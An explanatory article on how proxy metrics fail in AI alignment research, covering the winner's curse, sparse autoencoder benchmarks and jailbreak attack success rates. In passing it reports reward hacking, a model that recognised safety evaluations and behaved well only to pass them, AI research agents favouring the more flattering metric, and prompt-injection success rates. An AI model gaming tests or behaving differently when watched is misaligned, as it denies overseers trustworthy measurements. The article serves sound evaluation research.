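# When Proxy Metrics Become the Target in AI Alignment Research

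## What it means for a research metric to become the target

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and how to find out when they do not. Most of its results are numbers. For example, a team might propose a way to stop a chatbot from helping with bomb-making, or a way to tell from a network's internal state whether it is lying, and support the proposal with a refusal rate or a detection accuracy. The team cannot measure whether the method would make a system safer once people rely on it, so it uses the number as a proxy. Sometimes the team raises the number without making the system safer.

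A project's purpose is the safety result it exists to achieve, which researchers usually cannot measure directly. They instead judge methods by a proxy metric, a number they can measure. Project-level Goodharting occurs when researchers' choices, rather than a model's training, raise the proxy metric without serving the purpose.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, sets out its method in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It calls the real goal a "North Star". A "proxy task" is an objective task that gives feedback on the way to that goal. The team cares most about future models, which will differ from today's in many ways, so it thinks researchers can rarely study the goal directly. It considers a proxy task good if success would really change a researcher's mind about progress towards the goal. It also warns that researchers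 who optimise too hard for a proxy will fit its quirks without solving the underlying problem.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth grants that proxies let people make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure, and asks when maximising one does harm. In one worked example, the true value is the sum of two good things, x and y, but the proxy counts only x. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Maximising x from a starting point of (3, 3) leads to about (4.25, 0), which lowers the true value from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from (2, 2) leads to the same point, but raises the true value slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. If x is a benchmark score, y is robustness that the benchmark does not cover, and the limit is a team's working time, then a team with a well-rounded method has more to lose from chasing the score than a team with a weak one.

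### Origin of the idea

The name "Goodhart's law" comes from monetary policy. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls making the remark after central banks had each targeted the measure of money that had seemed to have the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures the banks had picked. Selection alone would produce some of that pattern, since when one relationship looks more stable than the others, its apparent stability is probably due partly to chance.

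Goodhart meant the line as a joke with limited evidence behind it. In a related law about social statistics, the social scientist Donald Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably came first, and that nobody laid out any of these laws formally. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities.

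### Reward hacking, fraud and poor metrics

Several other failures can also let a project score well on its metric without improving safety. Project-level Goodharting differs from these in that the researchers' own selection, tuning or reporting weakens the link between the metric and its purpose.

In reward hacking, a model in training finds behaviour that earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. The training algorithm is the optimiser, so reward hacking could happen even if the team ran its experiment once and published whatever came out. In project-level Goodharting, the team is the optimiser. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, treats the optimisation of benchmarks and of reward models as structurally similar problems of proxy measurement, but does not claim a single cause for both. Despite this similarity, an investigator has to look for reward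 hacking in the reward and the model's behaviour, and for project-level Goodharting in the project's history, which means checking how many versions the team tried and which scores it used to choose between them.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* predicts that training a model on a proxy for alignment makes the proxy worse, because a misaligned model will probably learn to pass it. It recommends using a good proxy to decide which training ideas to discard. This moves the selection from the training algorithm to the researchers. The advice makes sense when there are few ideas, since choosing among four training recipes exerts far less pressure than many thousands of training steps, but it weakens as the number of recipes grows.

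Unlike fraudulent numbers, which the researchers know to be false, a Goodharted number is genuine, and anyone who reruns the same evaluation on the same method will get roughly the same score. The failure also doesn't require bad intentions. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 argument that incentives spread bad science by a kind of natural selection. Selective reporting is the form closest to fraud. A team computes two defensible metrics and presents the one on which its method looks better, though every figure in the paper is true. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tests for this habit in AI systems that carry out research. It gives them a task with several equally justified metrics and uses controlled noise to make the metrics disagree, so that a consistent preference for the more favorable one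 becomes visible.

A poor metric fails before anyone optimises it. Psychologists would say that it lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. One way to distinguish a poor metric from one that failed because it became the target is to imagine picking at random from the variants the team considered. If the random variant's score would have given no information about safety, the metric was poor from the start. If that score would have been a fair guide to safety but the published variant's score is not, the team's choices caused the failure. Many projects have some of both problems.

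Researchers need more than good intentions to apply the test. In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, Amer (2026) agrees with the post's general direction but finds a central gap. DeepMind advises researchers to red-team their own proxies by actively looking for ways they fail. It does not explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had silently stopped tracking the goal, or who should check and when. The objection is fair because researchers cannot measure the goal directly. They can only detect that a proxy has stopped tracking it by using a second measurement that did not influence their choices.

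### Tools of the trade

Alignment projects share a few tools. A judge is a model or classifier that labels outputs as safe or unsafe, or scores them, and it replaces human raters when there are too many outputs to read. A baseline is what researchers compare a new method against, either a simpler method or no method at all. A held-out test uses data or tasks that played no part in building or choosing the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) extends this idea to metrics and recommends keeping some out of both training and model selection.

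The other tools work on a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those activations, for example to recognise deception. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct the activations accurately by combining only a few features from a large dictionary.

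### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a team that selects on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error. In the simplest model the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so a variant with a very high score probably has both high quality and a lucky error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic of the effects and the only unavoidable one, since no inexact metric escapes it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in GEPA, a program that improves the instructions given to a language model by trying out rewrites and returning the one with the best validation score. With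 only 16 validation items from a question-classification task, the validation score showed an improvement of 38.8 points. On 600 held-out items the improvement was 19.2. (GEPA's developers report their own results on separate test sets, so the gap concerns the score that the program selects on and not its published gains.)

Extremal Goodhart arises when selecting for a metric leads into a region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The same could happen in a safety project, for example with a lie detector described by Google DeepMind. Suppose that the lying transcripts in a benchmark often contain explicit admissions, such as a model's written reasoning that it should now lie. Among ordinary detectors, those with higher benchmark scores are also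 better at catching lies. After long tuning, however, the highest-scoring detectors recognise admissions and little else, so they fail on strategic deception, where the model writes no admission down.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a metric by a route that does not pass through the goal. The intervention may act on a shared cause of the two, on a step between them, or on the metric itself, as when a teacher changes the grades. Intervening on the metric itself is easy with language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that small edits to an evaluation prompt, such as a new answer format, can change scores dramatically. A team measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests could adjust the answer format until its judge recognises more of the replies as refusals. The refusal rate would rise without the model becoming any more cautious.

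Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent whose aims differ from those of whoever set the metric and whose behaviour breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal. In alignment research, this agent can be the model under test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising evaluations and chose the most ethical action to pass them. A team at Anthropic under Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Because the vector only partly suppressed the recognition, the 8% figure is not final either.

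The episode would become project-level Goodharting if a team compared many training recipes and kept the one with the lowest misalignment score, but the account doesn't describe researchers tuning a method to the test. Such a comparison would favour both recipes that teach a model to recognise tests and recipes that teach it to behave well. The causal evidence from the steering vector is also weak, because subtracting the vector might raise the misalignment rate through side effects on the model's behaviour while leaving its recognition of tests intact. DeepMind names this as a core difficulty of the exercise.

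The four mechanisms need different remedies. A larger test set reduces random error and therefore the regressional effect. It does not help when a detector depends on admissions, because a thousand transcripts of the same type contain the same cue as a hundred.

### The selection effect

The regressional mechanism, which statisticians call the winner's curse, has a simple mathematical form that gives a rough idea of how much of a published improvement might be luck. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) states that the observed performance of the best candidate is biased upwards.

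Suppose that a team builds n variants of a method, and that each variant's measured score M is the sum of its true quality Q and an error E. The derivation needs four assumptions:

- Q follows a normal distribution across variants, with standard deviation s.
- E follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation e, and is independent of Q.
- The variants are independent of one another.
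- The team keeps the variant with the highest score and looks at nothing else.

The measured scores then have standard deviation t = √(s² + e²). If κₙ is the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's score will be, on average, κₙ × t above the mean of all the variants.

Only part of that lead reflects true quality. When quality and error are independent and normal, a variant that scores d points above the mean has an expected true quality r × d points above the mean, where r = s²/(s² + e²). Here r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. The same formula applies to the winner because the team chose it by score alone. Its expected true lead is therefore r × κₙ × t, and the remaining (1 − r) × κₙ × t is error.

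For n = 100, the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives κₙ = 2.508. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) supports this value, giving 5.015 as the expected distance between the largest and smallest of 100 draws, half of which is due to the largest. If the true quality of the variants and the error each have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, then t is 2.83 and r is one half. The winner appears about 7.1 points above average but is truly about 3.5 above. If the error's standard deviation is 4 points instead, t rises to 4.47 and r falls to one fifth. The winner then appears about 11.2 points above average but is truly about 2.2 above.

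| Variants tried | Apparent lead, error of 2 points | True lead, error of 2 points | Apparent lead, error of 4 points | True lead, error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 12.3 | 2.5 |

The noisier test gives a higher top score but leads the team to pick a worse method. With a perfect test, the team would pick the best of the 100 variants, which would be 5.0 points above average. Testing more variants helps little, because with an error of 4 points, going from 16 variants to 100 adds 3.3 points to the apparent lead and about 0.7 to the true one.

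Errors of this size are ordinary. If a method succeeds about half the time, sampling alone gives its measured success rate a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on 625 independent test prompts and 4 points on about 156. Comparing two variants on the same prompts is somewhat less noisy, because only the prompts on which their results differ affect the comparison.

Hu and Tang checked a version of this model against data. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own task instructions, then scored each rewrite on a small selection set and on separate held-out items. Their model predicted the ratio of the winning rewrite's true lead to its measured lead with an average error of 0.064, across nine settings and test sizes from 8 to 256 items. Where the true effects included occasional disasters, assuming a normal distribution made the test look more reliable than it was. With 16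 test items, the winner's true lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

The leads in the table are measured against the average variant, which may be worse than what the team started with. After a first rewrite that often helped, only 4 to 39% of further rewrites in Hu and Tang's runs improved on the current instruction, and the mean effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Suppose the average variant scores 3 points below a baseline whose score has no error. With 100 variants and an error of 4 points, the winner appears 8.2 points better than the baseline but is actually about 0.8 points worse.

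### What counts as a variant

A project reaches n = 100 quickly. A team that trains linear probes at five layers of a network, with four prompt wordings and five values of a hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training), has 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 probes to choose from. If it then reports the better of two datasets, n is 200. Variants the team dropped after a glance at the score also count, even if the paper doesn't mention them. Random seeds count too, and they are a particularly bad source of variants when the claim is about a method rather than one trained copy of it. Reruns under different seeds differ mostly in luck, so s is close to zero and nearly all of the best seed's lead is error.

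Correlation between variants, however, makes the effect smaller. Versions of one method share code, data and test items, so their scores move together, and 100 versions behave like a smaller number of independent draws. Using the nominal n therefore gives an upper estimate of the effect, if the other assumptions hold.

Hill-climbing, in which a team repeatedly changes a method and keeps whatever raises a chosen score, adds to n at every round. Hu and Tang measured the accumulated effect in pre-registered experiments where models went through 20 rounds of four rewrites each, always against the same selection set. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with a 16-item set and by 1 to 5 points with a 256-item set. In a further experiment, a newer model started from an instruction that already worked well. The reported gains in the 16-item loops were 12.5 and 14.1 points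 on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

AI agents can now run such loops. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a template by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training file, runs it against a frozen evaluation and keeps only the changes that improve the result. Users who scaled up the loop identified Goodhart risk on the validation metric as its main weakness. When trying another variant takes only computing time, there is no natural limit on n, the number of variants tried.

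### When errors are not normal

In the calculation above, where errors are independent and normal, harder selection always brings some true improvement, however small. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a very weak form of the law when the gap between measure and goal is normally distributed. If the gap follows a power law, so that enormous errors are rare but possible, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal, and maximising it further then does harm.

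*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if quality and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of whatever passes selection falls back to the average without selection as the threshold rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and constructs a worse case, in which the error is heavy-tailed and its spread depends on the goal. The expected value of the goal then goes to zero, the lowest value it can take in that model.

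Benchmark scores usually run from 0 to 100, so these limits do not apply to them literally. The practical counterpart is a rare variant with a very large error, such as one that triggers a scoring bug or refuses every request and so gets a perfect safety score. Suppose that one variant in 200 has such a flaw. A team that tries 10 variants has about a 5% chance of trying a flawed one, and a team that tries 1,000 has about a 99% chance. If a flawed variant is among those tried, it will win the comparison because no sound method outscores it.

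## Reconstruction error and sparsity as measures of sparse autoencoders

Researchers spent years improving metrics for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although it was uncertain whether those metrics measured how well SAEs served their purpose. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so inspecting neurons one by one reveals little. Many researchers explain this by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions in activation space. Researchers train an SAE to recover those directions. If it succeeds, they can look for a direction that stands for, say, deception, check when it is active, and suppress it.

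### The objective and its metrics

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Each column of W_D is one direction in the SAE's dictionary, and the matching entry of h is the strength of that feature. Training minimises

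‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, and ‖h‖₁, the sum of the feature strengths, is a sparsity penalty weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and no single feature would need to mean anything. The objective doesn't measure whether the features are the right ones, because nobody knows the true features of a language model.

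Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of features with a non-zero strength. For fidelity they report the squared error, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains, or "loss recovered". This last metric measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the real activation:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

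H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If the three values are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. The percentage is high largely because the baseline replaces the activation with zeros, which ruins the model's predictions.

Lower L0 usually means worse fidelity, so researchers train SAEs at several sparsity levels and plot the trade-off. They prefer the design with the best fidelity at each L0.

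### How a wrong dictionary can tie with the true one

Suppose a model has a "French" feature in the direction (1, 0) and a "legal" feature in the direction (0, 1). A researcher trains SAEs on French contracts, where both features are always active and neither is ever twice as strong as the other. The activation (4, 5) means French at strength 4 and legal at strength 5.

The true dictionary, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), rebuilds this activation exactly from two active features. A mixed dictionary with directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) also rebuilds it exactly, since 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (4, 5). The same holds for every activation in the data. Both dictionaries have zero error, an L0 of 2 and a loss recovered of 1, but neither direction in the mixed dictionary represents French or legal language. The mixed dictionary also does better on the training objective, because once all directions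 have length 1, its strengths add up to about 6.7, compared with 9 for the true dictionary.

Texts in which French and legal language occur separately would break this tie, because the mixed dictionary cannot rebuild (4, 0) from positive strengths. But such variety does not always help. For example, each picture in a dataset might show a red or blue circle or square, where the four features have perpendicular directions and equal strength. The true dictionary (red, blue, circle, square) needs two active features per picture, while a dictionary of combinations (red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square) needs only one. If only one active feature is allowed, the true dictionary must leave out either the colour or the shape and loses half of each picture's squared length, while the dictionary of combinations still has no error.

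*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports the same effect in SAEs trained on a toy model with known features. When L0 was below the toy model's true value, the trained SAE reconstructed better than an SAE that contained the correct features, so a researcher who relied on the trade-off plot would have discarded the correct SAE.

### How the curve came to decide between designs

From 2024, researchers proposed many changes to the original ReLU design. TopK SAEs keep only the k strongest features for each activation, and BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a whole batch. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold that a feature must exceed to count as active. According to Karvonen and colleagues, researchers used the trade-off curve between sparsity and reconstruction error to guide most of these improvements and typically presented it as the main evidence for new designs, while results on interpretability were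 often inconclusive or secondary. They note that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly without giving any insight into the model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose members developed JumpReLU SAEs, spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for an interpretable representation of any activation. In December 2025, the team said it thought it had made significant tactical errors, and that it would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on concrete tasks than by improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. In the first six months after an influential 2023 Anthropic paper on SAEs, the team learned little about whether its hope was realistic. It found designs with a better loss recovered at a given sparsity, but could not say what the improvement meant. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody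 knew how much error was acceptable for any particular use.

The team has since given SAE research a lower priority. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, and says it could not have reached this judgement confidently from reconstruction scores. Its account relies on hindsight, and nobody can observe what the team would have learned in 2024 with other metrics. But the complaint that a lower error had no agreed meaning doesn't depend on hindsight.

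### Where SAEBench parts from the curve

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. The results conflicted most clearly for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size and require each one to reconstruct the activation on its own. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK ranked first on the trade-off curve between reconstruction error and sparsity, and Matryoshka ranked fifth of seven. In the usual range of L0, however, Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight metrics.

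One of these five is a measure of feature absorption, a fault that the sparsity penalty encourages. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate "pig" and "mammal" features has to activate both for a pig. It can activate one fewer feature by including the mammal direction in "pig" and not activating "mammal" for pigs. The feature labelled "mammal" then fails to activate for an arbitrary group of mammals. A safety monitor that relied on an absorbed feature would have similar gaps, and the feature's label would not show them.

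The metrics also diverged when Karvonen and colleagues enlarged the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and a team tracking only loss recovered would have missed this.

Large differences on the curve carried some information about quality. The original ReLU SAE came last on loss recovered, and all the other designs also beat it on four further metrics. Differences between the leading designs, which researchers were competing over, were much less informative. The curve was only a rough guide to the quality of a variant picked at random, and selecting among its top scorers removed much of its remaining value.

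### Random baselines

If standard metrics show that an SAE has learned real features, an SAE that cannot learn them should score much worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026, ICML) tested this in two ways.

They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK's dictionary had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200, even though it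 explained about 67% of the variance.

For real language models, where nobody knows the true features, the researchers trained SAEs with random parts:

- A frozen decoder keeps the dictionary's directions at their random starting values.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder fixes at random which activations each feature responds to, apart from a threshold that it learns.

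The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. Sparse probing tests whether a single feature can identify a labelled concept, such as a text's language. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without affecting related ones, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still associating the city with French.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
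|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Each baseline figure is the score of the best baseline on that metric. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, and neither achieves both scores. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

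The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has almost no chance of lying within the decoder's reach. However, a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder can learn a good deal. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces the possible 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68, and this small drop supports their argument better than the headline comparison does.

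The paper shows how little of a typical score depends on learning the right directions. Guessing scores 0.50 on sparse probing, so the SAE with a frozen decoder achieves nearly nine tenths of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. With more than 70,000 features in the dictionary, some will match a concept by luck. The paper does not show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, and it describes itself as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs.

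Explained variance, the metric in question, separated trained SAEs from the baselines in all 30 comparisons. Researchers have since begun to use such baselines beyond language models, with similar results. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) used random decoders as a control on DINOv2, a vision model, and the trained SAEs reconstructed every layer better with fewer active features. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared 18 frozen-decoder SAEs with 90 trained ones.

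### Interpretability scores and steering

Papers on SAEs often support the trade-off curve with an automated interpretability score. A language model describes a feature, and the same or another model then uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Someone who wants to control a model needs to know whether a higher score also means the features' directions make better steering vectors.

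Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They compared each SAE's interpretability score with its steering score, which was based on a language model's judgments of whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two scores was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and was indistinguishable from zero at an L0 of 160 or more.

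The researchers then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. Average steering scores roughly doubled, but τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability scores cannot identify the best SAEs for steering.

The first result is strong enough to show that the interpretability score cannot replace testing steering directly. The evidence that the correlation drops after selection is weaker, because the confidence intervals overlap (0.16 to 0.42 before selection and −0.06 to 0.22 after). The researchers also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best steering score. The best of several scores partly reflects lucky error, as in the winner's curse, and additional error would weaken any correlation.

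### Synthetic models with known features

If reconstruction and interpretability scores are both poor proxies, researchers need a way to check the metrics that replace them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces an artificial model for this purpose, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features often occur together, and others form hierarchies, such as "dog" under "animal". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 features on this model, because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE can hold.

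Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to remove as much of the remaining error as possible, reconstructed best but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs matched them best, despite poor reconstruction. When the researchers increased the overlap between the true features, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but matched the features less well. Its flexible method of choosing features let it use accidental overlaps to reduce the error, and a researcher who selected designs by reconstruction would have picked it for that reason.

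Korznikov and colleagues got a different result when they tested their own set of four designs on the same artificial model. At an L0 of 20, the order was TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka by both explained variance and feature recovery. Their training settings and recovery measure differed from those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and they did not test Matching Pursuit. Reconstruction can therefore rank designs correctly, depending on which ones are compared, even though its absolute level is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has found.

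### An audit of the replacement metrics

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (May 2026) audited six of the metrics in SAEBench, a benchmark he had helped create. He reran each metric on an unchanged SAE to measure noise, and tracked its score during training to see whether it rose and could be used to tell SAEs apart. He also compared scores on three of the metrics with how well SAEs recovered the true features in the SynthSAEBench model. Only these three, sparse probing and two metrics based on removing features, could be tested this way, because they don't require natural-language text or a real language model.

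Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when identifying a person's profession. It then measures how much deleting the gender features corrects the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features most important to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers still work.

| Metric | Noise between reruns | Correlation with recovery of true features | Chanin's advice |
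|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes (sparse probing with 113 datasets) | 0.2% | no separate test | use |
| Sparse probing with 5 datasets | 0.3 to 1.2% | 0.49 to 0.87 | use |
| Causal editing, main score | 0.2% | no test possible | use |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | no test possible | use |
| SCR | 3 to 7% | −0.64 to 0.65 | avoid |
| TPP | 3 to 39% | about 0 at the standard setting | avoid |

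At the standard setting, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE that Chanin constructed from the true features. SCR's correlation with true recovery was positive when the metric deleted 10 features and strongly negative when it deleted 500. At some settings, SCR and TPP scores also fell during training, which would imply that training made the SAE worse.

The metrics that passed have weaknesses too. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that its features no longer pointed in their own directions, sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability scores stayed the same within noise. These three metrics only test when a feature is active, so they would not have revealed the damage to someone who planned to steer a model with the shuffled SAE. The causal editing score did fall, from 0.70 to 0.29.

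Small differences between SAEs are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three random seeds for each. On nine of the 34 scores he computed, a different version came first with each seed. Only seven scores distinguished the versions reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. Rankings from different metrics correlated moderately for very different SAEs (0.44 on average) but hardly at all for similar ones (0.08). A developer testing small design changes is comparing similar SAEs, and in a single run of the benchmark the best score will often be due to chance.

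The audit weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five SAEBench metrics on which they led. It does not affect their lead on absorption, which Chanin did not audit, or on sparse probing and causal editing. The audit is limited by its artificial model, in which every feature is a straight direction, which may not be true of language models. The correlation between SCR and true recovery also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of that model, although Chanin tested only five trained SAEs on each.

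### The case for keeping the curve

Karvonen and colleagues still regard the trade-off curve as "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs badly has lost part of what the model computes, and that part might be what a safety researcher is looking for. The comparisons with random baselines support this view, because explained variance was the only metric that separated trained SAEs from random ones every time. Chanin likewise found that squared error distinguished SAEs more clearly than any of the newer metrics. Across four very different SAEs, the differences in squared error were about 14 times as large as its fluctuations during training, compared with 5 to 7 times for sae-probes.

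However, a stable metric can still measure the wrong thing, and squared error has an advantage here because SAEs train on it directly. It is reasonable to call good reconstruction "necessary" if that means a good SAE must reconstruct much better than a random one, but not if it means the SAE must reconstruct better than its rivals. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the SAE with the correct features reconstructed worse than its rival whenever L0 was too low. Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model, so a team cannot tell from the curve whether its L0 is too low. The team can use the curve to reject an SAE that barely beats one with a frozen decoder, but a slightly higher curve is not a good reason to choose one trained SAE over another.

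## Attack success rates as measures of safety

A jailbreak is a prompt or procedure that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually measure a jailbreak's attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the attack as successful. ASR looks much closer to what researchers want to measure than reconstruction error does. However, teams that develop attacks want a high ASR and teams that develop defences want a low one, and either can change it substantially by changing how they run the test.

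### What the rate depends on

Suppose a researcher tests n harmful requests and allows up to K attempts at each. Let qᵢ be the i-th request, yᵢₜ the model's response on attempt t, and J the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common form of the rate:

ASR = (1/n) × (number of requests qᵢ for which J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 on at least one attempt t ≤ K)

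The rate therefore depends on the requests, the judge and K. It also depends on the model's settings, including the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Despite its name, the rate counts requests rather than attacks, so an attack that fails 99 times on a request and then succeeds once gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, that chance is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and about 98% for 400, although the attack itself has not improved.

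This formula holds for a single request but not for an average over requests of different difficulty. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads. A strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If p were 0.047 in every case, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The most likely explanation for the lower observed rates is that some cases were much harder to break than others.

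The spread of difficulty across requests also determines how fast the ASR grows with more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower ASR at one attempt had the higher ASR by 15 attempts. To predict the rate at 1,000 attempts, a researcher could make 100 attempts at each request and put each observed success rate into the formula. That method treats any request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable, and its predictions were off by 12.0 percentage points on average. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a smooth distribution to the success probabilities, which allows for requests that succeed very rarely, and cut the average error to 1.7 points.

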